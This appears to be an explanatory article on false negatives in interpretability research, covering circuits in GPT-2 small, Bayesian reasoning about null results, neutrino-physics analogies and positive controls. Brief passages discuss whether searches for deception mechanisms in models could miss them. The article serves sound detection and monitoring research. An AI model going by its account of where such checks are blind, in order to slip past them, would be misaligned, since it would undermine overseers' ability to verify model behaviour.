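# False negatives in interpretability: how the choice of measurement can hide a real mechanism, and when to doubt the instrument

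## What a null result in interpretability is

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a model does by examining the numbers inside it as well as its outputs. Researchers look for mechanisms, the internal parts and steps by which a model produces a given behaviour, and quite often find none. A null result is a measurement that shows no effect distinguishable from chance or from the control. Either the mechanism is absent, or it is present and the instrument failed to detect it, in which case the null result is a false negative. "Instrument" here means the prompt, dataset, probe or intervention, score and detection threshold together.

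The difference matters because people want to use null results as assurances. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists verifying that a model lacks a capability among the tasks that most call for mechanistic methods, because tests of behaviour can only confirm that a capability is present. If a developer searches a model for signs of deception and finds none, the value of that result as an assurance depends heavily on whether the search could have found any.

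### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. A head "attends" to the positions it reads from, some more strongly than others. The MLP then transforms the information at each position separately. The numbers the model computes at a given layer and token are its activations there.

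Neither sort of component overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving some rescaling aside, the total after layer ℓ is

total(ℓ) = starting list + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)].

Because this is a sum, a researcher can remove or swap one term and see how that affects the rest of the model. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total at the final token by the unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a logit, a raw score that the model then converts into a probability. If one token's logit is higher than another's by *d*, its probability is *e*^*d* times the other's.

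Indirect object identification is a standard test case. In an example from Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". The mean over 100,000 such sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

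### Four ways to look

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. For the sentence above, a researcher might record the activation at the final "to" in thousands of similar sentences, label each by whether the right answer is the first or second name, train the classifier on most of them, and test it on the rest. High accuracy means that the activations contain the property in a form the classifier can use. Accuracy at chance is an ambiguous null result because, as Barez and colleagues note, either the information is missing or the probe is not expressive enough to extract it.

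Ablation removes a component's contribution to test whether the behaviour gets worse. The crude way is to set the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an average level of activity, so they replaced the output with its mean over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The mean keeps the information that a name belongs in a given place, but removes which name it was and whether it occurred twice. If the logit difference barely changes after the replacement, the result is null.

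Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from a run on another input. It takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean sentence and stores the activations, then runs it on a corrupted sentence, say with the second "John" changed to "Mary" so that "John" becomes the right answer. The third run repeats the corrupted one but puts a single stored activation in place. Writing LD for the logit difference, the effect is

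(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted),

which is 0 if the patch restores nothing and 1 if it restores the clean behaviour fully. Patching can also go the other way, from the corrupted sentence into the clean one, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the two directions can pick out different components. In either direction the method traces only the difference between the two prompts. A head that does the same thing in both sentences, registering for instance that some name should come next, scores zero however much the model depends on it.

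The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the output. It multiplies the layer's activation by the unembedding matrix, skipping all the layers in between, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The eventual answer sometimes moves up the list from layer to layer, but a list of gibberish does not show that the layer is empty. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens shows nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens, which first applies a learned translation for each layer, gets readable predictions from those earlier layers. The logit lens result therefore looks like a false negative, although Barez and colleagues caution that the learned translation may hide intermediate steps and make a middle layer look more like the final output than it is.

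### A circuit to test against

Wang and colleagues used ablation and a finer form of patching to trace the task to a circuit, a subset of components that together produce the behaviour. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Four kinds of head matter most here. Researchers number heads by layer and then by position within the layer. The groupings below are the published ones, and *ObserverBench* (2026) restates all of them except the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John).

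| Kind of head | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the final token to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their logits |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads: two in layer 9, four in layer 10 and two in layer 11 | Take over when an experimenter ablates the name movers |

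The other nine heads detect the repetition and pass this information to the S-inhibition heads. It is less clear why a model would have heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge, so that the model's loss is lower when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023), by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, is devoted to one of them, head 10.7.

This circuit is useful for judging null results because its mechanism is already known. If an experimenter ablates or patches a name mover and sees no effect, they know the fault lies in the experiment. The circuit reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference on its own, but it is incomplete. A deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit omits.

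### The measurement as a chain

The first principle in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is to ask how much of an interpretation depends on how the researcher measured. It helps to break the measurement into a chain of six links, each of which can fail by itself: expectation, prompt, dataset, probe or intervention, score and threshold.

Researchers decide what to look for, where to look, and which direction of effect counts based on what they expect to find. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed the task through the training of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model prefers the wrong, repeated name. At this stage, replacing the activation at the second "John" with random numbers raised the mean logit difference by 0.92. In the finished model,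 the same replacement lowered it by 4.13. A researcher who counted only drops as evidence would have recorded nothing in the early model. Because the effect changes sign, it is probably also close to zero for some stretch of training in between, even for a researcher who counts both rises and drops.

The prompt has to elicit the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence that mentioned the right name a second time ("Mary had a good day"), the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, leaving much less for an ablation to remove.

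A comparison can only reveal the effects of what varies in the dataset. The heads that detect a repeated name mainly pass on where it first occurred. When Wang and colleagues patched these heads with outputs from sentences in which that position signal differed, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place, the drop was under 8%. The heads, intervention and score were the same in both cases, but an experimenter with only the second dataset would have ruled these heads out.

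The MLPs in GPT-2 small show how the choice of intervention can hide a real mechanism. When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLPs one at a time, the model still did the task well, except when they ablated the one in the first layer. But it couldn't do the task at all when they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer together.

A score can be too coarse to detect a small effect. If a model always outputs its top-scoring token, an intervention changes its text only if it changes which token scores highest. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of what models' explanations of themselves rest on, found an effect of exactly zero on the text of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in 1,126 of 1,164 cases. The paper attributes these zeros to quantization, the rounding of small changes down to nothing, and does not treat them as evidence of no effect.

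The last choice is the threshold. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its patching effect was two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. Using a corrupted sentence of the kind described above and the logit difference as the score, they detected both negative name movers but only one of the three name movers. They do not attribute the misses to the threshold alone, and conclude that finding the whole circuit also takes path patching, which follows single connections between components, and a lot of inspection by hand.

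In each of these cases, the experimenter sees a number near zero or a head missing from a list, and would see the same if the mechanism did not exist. The risks also accumulate. If each of the six links independently had a 90% chance of being sound, the whole chain would have only a 53% chance.

### What a null may mean

People take a null result to support at least four claims. The most modest is that the instrument detected nothing, which only reports what happened. The other three are about the model: that it lacks the information, that it has the information but doesn't use it, or that it uses the information but not on the tested inputs. Each of these three needs evidence beyond the null result.

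Absence is hard to establish because a probe tests one place for one form of encoding. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision model that counts objects in an image. In the middle layers, probes on the patches containing objects recovered the count poorly, yet replacing those patches' activations with ones from another image, a method called activation patching, changed the model's answer. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but patching had no effect. A researcher using only probes would have concluded that the middle layers held little information about the count, and one using only patching would have concluded the same about the final layers.

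The final layers in that experiment are a fair example of information that is present but unused, at least by the route the patch tested. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a probe identified the correct answer with 73.9% accuracy, 37 times the chance rate, on trials where the model had just given a wrong one. However, Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour after removing information does not prove the model wasn't using it, because the model may have a second copy or reach the answer another way.

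A null result can depend on the inputs. If the example is changed to "When John and Mary went to the office, Alice gave a book to", no name occurs twice, so the S-inhibition heads have no repeated name to steer away from, and ablating them should have little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that a patching result applies only to the prompts it was measured on.

One experiment shows how much these claims can differ. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small models to close nested brackets in the right order and asked whether the models use depth, the number of brackets open at a given point. Ablating the directions that encode depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task.

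Missing information cannot explain that null result, because a probe predicted depth from the activations with a correlation of about 0.67. The paper's main reading is that the models did not use the information. This seems to fit, especially because blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy by 97 percentage points. But interventions inside the attention computation showed that the depth and distance directions help determine where the model attends. The information was therefore probably in use, through a channel that the ablation did not disturb enough to matter. The inputs may also have contributed to the null result, since every test string needed only one matching bracket, and the paper allows that tasks combining several such quantities could depend on them more. The ablation by itself shows only that removing these directions from these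 models, on these strings, did not change the score.

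## How much prior expectation should count against a null result

When a researcher expects to find a mechanism and gets a null result, either the expectation or the instrument may be wrong. The researcher can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, to calculate how much to doubt each. This requires estimating how probable the mechanism was beforehand, how probable it was that the instrument works, and how often a working instrument errs. These estimates are usually guesses, but an example shows which ones matter.

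### Dividing the doubt

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that a mechanism exists and a 50% chance that the instrument works. A working instrument detects the mechanism 95% of the time when it exists, and gives a false positive 5% of the time when it doesn't. A blind instrument reports an effect 5% of the time in either case. If the existence of the mechanism and the state of the instrument are independent, there are four possible situations.

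| Situation | Probability beforehand | Chance of a null | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism present, instrument works | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |
| Mechanism present, instrument blind | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.4275 |
| Mechanism absent, instrument works | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Mechanism absent, instrument blind | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

The products add up to 0.545, the overall chance of a null. The two rows with a blind instrument contribute 0.475 of this, so the probability that the instrument is blind rises from 0.50 to 0.475 / 0.545 = 0.87. The two rows with the mechanism present contribute 0.45, so the probability that it exists falls from 0.90 to 0.45 / 0.545 = 0.83, and this researcher should mostly suspect the instrument.

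The same sum with other starting points gives quite different answers.

| Mechanism exists (before) | Instrument works (before) | Instrument is blind (after a null) | Mechanism exists (after a null) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

In the last row, the researcher had good reason to trust the instrument beforehand. The rows with the mechanism present now contribute 0.9 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0855, and the rows with it absent contribute 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The same null result therefore lowers the mechanism's probability from the same prior of 0.9 to 0.0855 / 0.1805, or about 0.47.

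It is easier to see why in terms of odds. A null multiplies the odds that the mechanism exists by

(chance of a null if the mechanism exists) / (chance of a null if it does not).

This ratio is 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.53 when the instrument has a 50% chance of working, and 0.095 / 0.95 = 0.10 when it has a 95% chance. Neither figure depends on how strongly the researcher expected the mechanism. That expectation sets the starting odds, here 9 to 1, and the instrument's quality determines how far a null result shifts them. Even a null from an instrument that certainly works would lower the probability only from 0.9 to 0.32, because the instrument still misses one mechanism in twenty.

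The calculation already lowers the researcher's confidence in the instrument after a null result. A researcher who is disappointed by the null and lowers that confidence from 0.95 to 0.5 before calculating has counted the same result twice. It is safer to write down both the prior for the mechanism and the confidence in the instrument before running the experiment.

Repeating the experiment with the same instrument adds little evidence. If the researcher in the first example does this and gets a second null, the mechanism's probability only falls from 0.826 to 0.819, because a blind instrument will nearly always give another null. A null from a different instrument, with the same error rates and even odds of working but no faults in common with the first, would lower it to 0.71.

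### The Duhem problem

Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. No experiment tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction always requires further assumptions, called auxiliary hypotheses. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure does not show which. In interpretability, the auxiliary hypotheses are that each step in the measurement is sound.

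Jon Dorling proposed a Bayesian solution to Duhem's problem in 1979, then restated and extended it in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982). His original example was the moon, which appeared to be speeding up slightly over the centuries. Laplace had calculated that Newtonian theory explained this, but in the nineteenth century Adams found an error in the calculation, and the theory no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that disturbances such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

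Dorling wanted to know whether this was rational or just stubborn. He guessed that a typical astronomer gave Newtonian theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.6. He also guessed that only 2% of the probability astronomers gave to rival theories belonged to theories that could explain the speeding-up without tidal friction or something like it. His formula is

new odds on the theory = old odds / (1 + *r* × odds on the auxiliary),

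where *r* is that 2% share. The old odds are 9 and the odds on the auxiliary are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the new odds are 9 / 1.03, or about 8.74. Newtonian theory therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the auxiliary hypothesis collapses from 0.6 to 0.003. Even if the astronomer had been 99% sure of the auxiliary, it would have fallen to 0.165 and the theory only to 0.75. Dorling concluded that the prior probabilities matter less than whether the theory's rivals can explain the result.

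After a null result, the hypothesis that a mechanism exists can't be treated as generously as Newton's theory, because the rival hypothesis, that the mechanism does not exist, predicts a null perfectly well. That makes *r* equal to 1, which is how Dorling treats a crucial experiment between two theories. With even odds on the instrument, the formula gives odds of 9 / 2 = 4.5, or a probability of 0.82. This is slightly below the 0.83 in the first table because the formula leaves out the error rates.

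Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), objected that the standard solution begs the question against anyone who believes that the blame cannot be divided. He proposed isolating one part of the evidence, the discovery that the hypothesis and the auxiliary are not both true. If the two are independent, with probabilities *h* and *a*, the hypothesis goes from *h* to

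*h*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ha*).

For *h* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.5 this is again 0.82. On this formula, whichever assumption was more probable beforehand loses the smaller share of its probability. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that the idealisation is too strong, because evidence can bear on a hypothesis without refuting the pair. Null results support their objection. With a 0.95 prior probability that the instrument works, Strevens's formula lowers the mechanism's probability from 0.9 to 0.31, well below the 0.47 in the second table, because it ignores the chance that a working instrument misses the mechanism.

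*Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (Mayo, 1997) raises a more basic objection. If an astronomer swaps the numbers for the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis in Dorling's example, the same theorem leads them to blame the theory instead. The calculation therefore describes what someone with certain beliefs ought to conclude, but gives no reason to hold those beliefs. Mayo points out that scientists do not accept an excuse for a failed prediction until they have independent evidence for it, and argues that they should test an auxiliary hypothesis separately, however much they believe in the main theory.

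This is right about the 0.87 in the example, which is a good reason to examine the instrument but a poor reason to publish the claim that it is broken. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the strength of a null result as evidence depends largely on confidence in the instrument, which supports Mayo's demand for separate tests. Hartmann (2024) similarly defends Bayesian reasoning as a guide to method, while doubting that reconstructions of history like Dorling's would have impressed the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Gershman (2019) cites the discovery of Neptune to show that an auxiliary hypothesis added to save a theory can also lead to a discovery. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers saved Newton's theory by supposing that there was an unseen planet, and then they found it. But astronomers could use that supposition to work out where to point a telescope,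 and "the probe must have missed it" is comparable only if it also leads to a test.

### Absence of evidence

Elliott Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) examines the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence by comparing how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. If finding a fossil is more probable when an intermediate species existed than when it did not, then failing to find one must count against the species at least a little. How much it counts depends on how probable the find was. Sober also discusses fishing with a net that can only hold large fish. A catch without small fish is then equally probable whatever lives in the lake, so it is no evidence about whether the lake has small fish. Similarly, a null from a blind instrument is no evidence against a mechanism, because its probability is 0.95 whether or not the mechanism exists.

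The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes an experiment designed to record a collision only if it produced a muon, a heavy relative of the electron. The experiment could never have recorded weak neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction that theorists were keen to find, because these currents do not produce muons. The experimenters changed the design after others stressed to them how much the theory mattered. A strong expectation was useful here because it made people ask what the detector could record before they had a null result to explain.

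Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence counts only when finding something was highly expected. Geologists and palaeontologists often argue from absence, though they rarely have such high expectations. Brewer thinks this is justified because an absence gives them a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses. This describes the early use of a null result well, but it does not really count against Sober's comparison, which only requires that a find be more probable if the thing exists than if it doesn't. Weak nulls can also accumulate. If ten independent searches each have a 20% chance of detecting a mechanism and a 5% false positive rate, ten nulls multiply the odds that the mechanism exists by (0.80 / 0.95)^10, or about 0.18.

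This assumes that one can judge the instrument without already knowing the answer. The sociologist Harry Collins doubted that this is always possible. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* summarises his example, the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 Joseph Weber claimed that large aluminium bars in his laboratory were detecting about seven signals a day. Six other detectors found nothing. To know who was right, physicists needed to know who had a good detector. But a good detector is one that gives the correct result, and the correct result was what they were arguing about. Collins called this the experimenters' regress, and concluded that scientists escape it by negotiation, in which reputation and careers play a part.

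The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied that the physicists had better grounds than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their own detectors and found them, whereas Weber's analysis method missed such pulses. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and tried Weber's method on their own data without finding any waves. Collins answered that the pulses need not have ended the dispute, because Weber could have denied that they resemble gravitational waves. He added that he had never called the critics irrational.

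Franklin's argument is stronger for most purposes, because calibration gives evidence about the instrument that does not depend on the disputed result. But Collins is right that calibration assumes the unknown signal resembles the known one. Franklin calls the gravitational-wave case untypical of physics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, but it may be more typical of interpretability. An experimenter can check a patching method on the name movers in GPT-2 small, but this gives weaker evidence about whether the method would detect a mechanism for deception, which nobody has mapped and which might look quite different.

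### Strong and weak expectations

A prior of 0.9 needs a reason, and the best one is that the model does something it could not do without the information. Suppose the right answer is the first name in half the sentences about John and Mary and the second name in the other half, and no shortcut gives it away. A model can then beat chance only if it distinguishes the name that occurs once from the name that occurs twice. The output of GPT-2 small depends on the sentence only through its activations, so the activations at each layer, taken over all tokens, must carry at least as much information about the answer as the output does (the data processing inequality). Since the model is 99.3% accurate on this balanced choice, they must carry at least 0.94 bits out of a possible 1.

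If a probe finds nothing in such a model, the information is still somewhere, but the argument does not establish where. At a middle layer, it may be at a different token from the one the researcher probed. The first layers may contain it only in the sense that they contain the names themselves.

A proof that the task requires some information is just as strong, but it doesn't establish how the model gets that information. With two kinds of bracket and *d* of them open, there are 2^*d* possible sequences, and each needs a different string to close it. Any system that closes all of them correctly has to distinguish 2^*d* cases, which takes *d* bits. But the system need not count how deep the nesting goes. A transformer can look back at the earlier brackets, as the small models that Sharma and colleagues studied did when they attended to the matching one. The proof would therefore justify near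 certainty that the model has access to the order of the open brackets, but not that it has a depth counter.

Finding the same mechanism in related models is also good evidence, though weaker. The name movers in GPT-2 small make it reasonable to look for something similar in another language model that does the task well. But models can do the same task differently, and even one model can change how it does a task as it trains, as Dahiya and Blondin found. The expectation is stronger if several models share the mechanism, and if they resemble the new one in design and performance.

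Analogy with people is a much weaker reason to doubt a null result. A person counting the apples in a picture keeps a running total, but a vision model that processes every part of the image in parallel has no obvious need for one, so failing to find one is hardly surprising. Hope is an even weaker reason. A developer may want a single direction in the activations to reveal when a model is lying, but the usefulness of such a direction has no bearing on whether it exists.

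One earlier paper reporting a mechanism should count somewhat against a null result, but less than people tend to let it. If twenty groups look for a mechanism that does not exist, each with a 5% false positive rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get a positive result, and that group is the most likely to publish. Expectations can also shape the earlier result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein and de Haas stopped looking for errors in their measurement of the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, a magnetic property, when they got the value 1, which agreed with their theory. Repeated measurements by others disagreed with that value.

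A researcher with only these weaker grounds belongs near the 0.1 row of the second table, where a null result raises the probability that the instrument is blind only from 0.50 to 0.52. The instrument may still be worth checking, but the null result adds almost no reason to do so.

### Two anomalies in neutrino physics

Physicists have also had to choose between trusting an expectation and trusting an instrument, and two well-known cases ended in opposite ways. Both involved neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter. In September 2011, the team running the OPERA detector under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain announced that neutrinos from the CERN laboratory, 730 km away, were arriving about 60 billionths of a second before light would have. The result was significant at about six standard deviations, so chance was not a plausible explanation.

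The prior expectation against OPERA's result was very strong. Special relativity had survived a century of tests, including one with neutrinos. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) note in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* that observations of a supernova in 1987 had shown that neutrinos travelled at the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, although at much lower energies. OPERA's discrepancy was about one part in 40,000, more than ten thousand times that limit. Science News' *Loose cable blamed for speedy neutrinos* quotes a Nobel laureate who had never believed that the result could be true.

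The team repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, so they could time each neutrino. Twenty neutrinos appeared to arrive about 62 billionths of a second early. This ruled out errors in matching neutrinos to the long pulses of the first experiment, but the new measurement used the same faulty timing system. An optical fibre that carried the time signal to the underground detector was not fully screwed in. The signal reached the detector's clock 73 billionths of a second late, so the clock ran behind and recorded each neutrino as too early. A second fault, an oscillator that ticked slightly too fast, partly offset this error.

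Reasoning from relativity could not have identified the fibre as the problem. The physicist Matt Strassler describes how team members screwed it in tightly and saw the delay return to its old value. Records of cosmic-ray particles that had passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector showed a matching shift in OPERA's clock between 2008 and 2011. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, measured neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. After the corrections, Adam and colleagues put the early arrival at 6.5 billionths of a second, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of about 7 and 8 billionths, so the result was consistent with zero.

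The solar neutrino deficit is a case where the instrument was right. From the late 1960s, Raymond Davis counted neutrinos from the Sun using a huge tank of dry-cleaning fluid in the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota. Very rarely, a neutrino turned a chlorine atom in the fluid into radioactive argon. Davis extracted the argon, counted the atoms, and found only about a third as many as John Bahcall's model of the Sun predicted.

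It was natural to doubt the experiment, which involved finding a few dozen atoms in some 600 tonnes of liquid. But Davis added known amounts of argon to the tank and recovered nearly all of it, and later detectors that used water or gallium instead of chlorine also found too few neutrinos. The model of the Sun could also have been wrong, but in the 1990s, measurements of vibrations at the Sun's surface agreed closely with it. The remaining possibility was an error in the accepted account of neutrinos, in which they have no mass and cannot change from one of their three types into another.

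This account had much less support than relativity did. No experiment had shown that neutrinos had zero mass, and Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo had already suggested in 1969 that solar neutrinos might change type on their way to Earth. In 2001 and 2002, physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada confirmed that they do. Their detector could count the electron type, which is the only type the Sun produces, separately from the total of all three. Only about a third of the neutrinos that arrived were of the electron type, but the total matched Bahcall's prediction. Davis's count was correct, but it did not show that the Sun was producing too few neutrinos, because most of them had changed into types that chlorine could not detect.

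## Testing whether the instrument could have detected the effect

Davis could defend his low count of solar neutrinos because he had tested his method on known amounts of argon. An interpretability researcher with a null result needs the same kind of evidence, which is easiest to collect before the main experiment. They should run a positive control, which tests the instrument on an effect known to be present, and then plant effects of several known sizes to see how often the instrument detects each. They should also calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect the measurement would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. Good results on these tests justify the high initial confidence in the instrument that made a null result strong evidence against an effect in the Bayesian example.

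### Positive controls

A positive control should use the same layer, token position and score as the main measurement. Suppose a researcher patches an unfamiliar head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small at the final "to", and the logit difference does not change. They can repeat the test on head 9.9, a known name mover in the same layer, at the same token and with the same score. If the logit difference changes this time, the sentences, code and score all work at that layer and token. If it doesn't, the researcher can't conclude anything about the unfamiliar head from the first null result.

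Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a measurement that failed because of the token position. It tested whether certain directions in the activations of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, lie inside a three-dimensional subspace that represents moral content. The score, from 0 to 1, was the share of a direction's length inside the subspace. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson scored directions already known to be moral, holding each one out in turn. At the last token before the model's reply, they scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, which was 0.557. Since even known moral directions scored within the range of random ones, a low score at that token could not show that a direction lay outside the subspace.

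The control failed at this token because activations there vary in only about 15 effective dimensions. In a space that narrow, any direction overlaps with a three-dimensional subspace by roughly √(3/14.7) = 0.45, which is about what the controls scored. In the body of the same texts, the activations had 40 or more effective dimensions, and the control worked. Avoiding all narrow positions instead of running the control would have been a mistake for another model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its activations at the corresponding token are narrower still, yet its control scored 0.53, against 0.48 for random directions.

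The random baseline can also hide a real effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate accounts for 59% of the variance in the activations, so nearly all the random directions lined up with it. This raised the baseline's 95th percentile to 0.92, which hardly any real direction could have beaten. Rescaling each coordinate by its own spread helped, but two reasonable corrections led to opposite conclusions for one measurement.

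In Llama-3.1-8B, the outcome already stood at 83–100% before the patch, which left it almost no room to move. The patch had consistently shifted this outcome by 0.083 in OLMo, but in Llama its effect was erratic, with a standard deviation of 0.31 and no consistent sign, which made the patch look broken. Reblitz-Richardson checked a second outcome that the same patch should affect, a moral judgement by the model, and it moved consistently. The patch therefore worked, and the problem was the first outcome. Recording a second outcome routinely is worthwhile because it takes little effort and can distinguish a broken intervention from a score stuck at its limit.

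All of these cases come from one research programme that used four models and observed each problem in only one or two of them. They include only the failures that somebody caught, so we can't tell how many went unnoticed. The arithmetic of narrow spaces and ceilings applies anywhere, but these cases don't show how often such failures occur in other people's work.

### When the control itself fails

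A positive control can fail because it was badly designed, even if the instrument works. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers matched each feature to the next token it was most strongly associated with, then tested whether removing the feature's contribution harmed the model's prediction of that token more than its other predictions. About 45% of the features passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about equally active but associated with other tokens. The remaining 55% might have had no such effect, or the test might have missed it.

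To find out, the researchers removed directions that should matter by construction. For each token, they calculated the gradient of its logit, the direction in activation space that raises the logit fastest. They ran this positive control on two sizes of Pythia model, at two layers in each.

| Model and layer | Gradient directions detected | Gradient directions with the wrong relative effect | Features detected |
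|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% |

A "wrong relative effect" means that removing the direction harmed the prediction of its token less than other predictions. The researchers accepted the control only in models where this happened less than 10% of the time, so the control validated the ablation test in the smaller model but not in the larger one. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the gradient directions and 40% of the features. If the test is equally sensitive to both, about 0.40 / 0.90 = 44% of the features really have the effect, and missed detections explain little of the shortfall. That is a big assumption, because a direction chosen for its influence on a logit may well be easier to detect than an ordinary feature.

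At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, the test detected only 7% of the gradient directions, but it detected 42% of the features and just 2% of the matched control features. A test unable to detect effects could not have separated the features from their matched controls. The gradient directions were probably an unsuitable control, perhaps because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while removing a whole direction is a large one. It would be sensible to look for a better control before trusting the test or rejecting it.

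The researchers also tried adding each feature where it was normally inactive. This gave a positive result for 100 of the 222 features that ablation had not supported. Some of the 100 may be false positives, because the researchers ran no matched controls for this intervention, but the result suggests that many of the null results from ablation were specific to that method.

Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, nearly discarded good data because of a badly specified control. The data were EEG recordings of people listening to sounds. As a control, they checked for a brain response to the start of each sound. The control failed for two reasons. They looked in the first 300 milliseconds, where the classic response occurs, but the response in these recordings peaked at 452 milliseconds. They also compared it with later stretches of each trial, which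 had a different level of noise. Once they fixed both problems, the response was clear (p = 0.0001).

### Planting effects of known size

A positive control tests one effect size, and often a large one, because researchers choose effects they are sure of. Planting effects shows how detection depends on size. For a probe, the procedure could be:

1. Take real activations from the layer and token of interest, and assign the labels at random so that there is nothing to find.
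2. Add a fixed vector of chosen length to every activation that has one of the labels.
3. Run the whole analysis, including the final threshold, and record whether it reports an effect.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times with new random labels, then do the same for other lengths, including zero.

The researcher then plots the detection rate against the length of the vector. At length zero, the rate should equal the intended false positive rate, usually 5%. The length at which the curve crosses 80% is the minimum detectable effect. With 200 repetitions, a detection rate of 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

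Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, plotted such curves for a probe designed to detect contamination (a model having seen a benchmark's questions during training). Braun used two kinds of synthetic activations, one simple and one with some of the irregularities of a real transformer. For a planted effect of size 1.5, the detection rates were 86% and 78%. Both reached 100% by size 3, and the test was underpowered below about size 1. Each rate came from only 40 to 60 simulated datasets, so the difference between 86% and 78% means little. A bigger limitation is that Braun could not convert these sizes into the number of times a model had seen a question, which is what a user of the test would want to know. Where possible, it is better to plant effects in meaningful units, such as a fraction of the clean logit difference.

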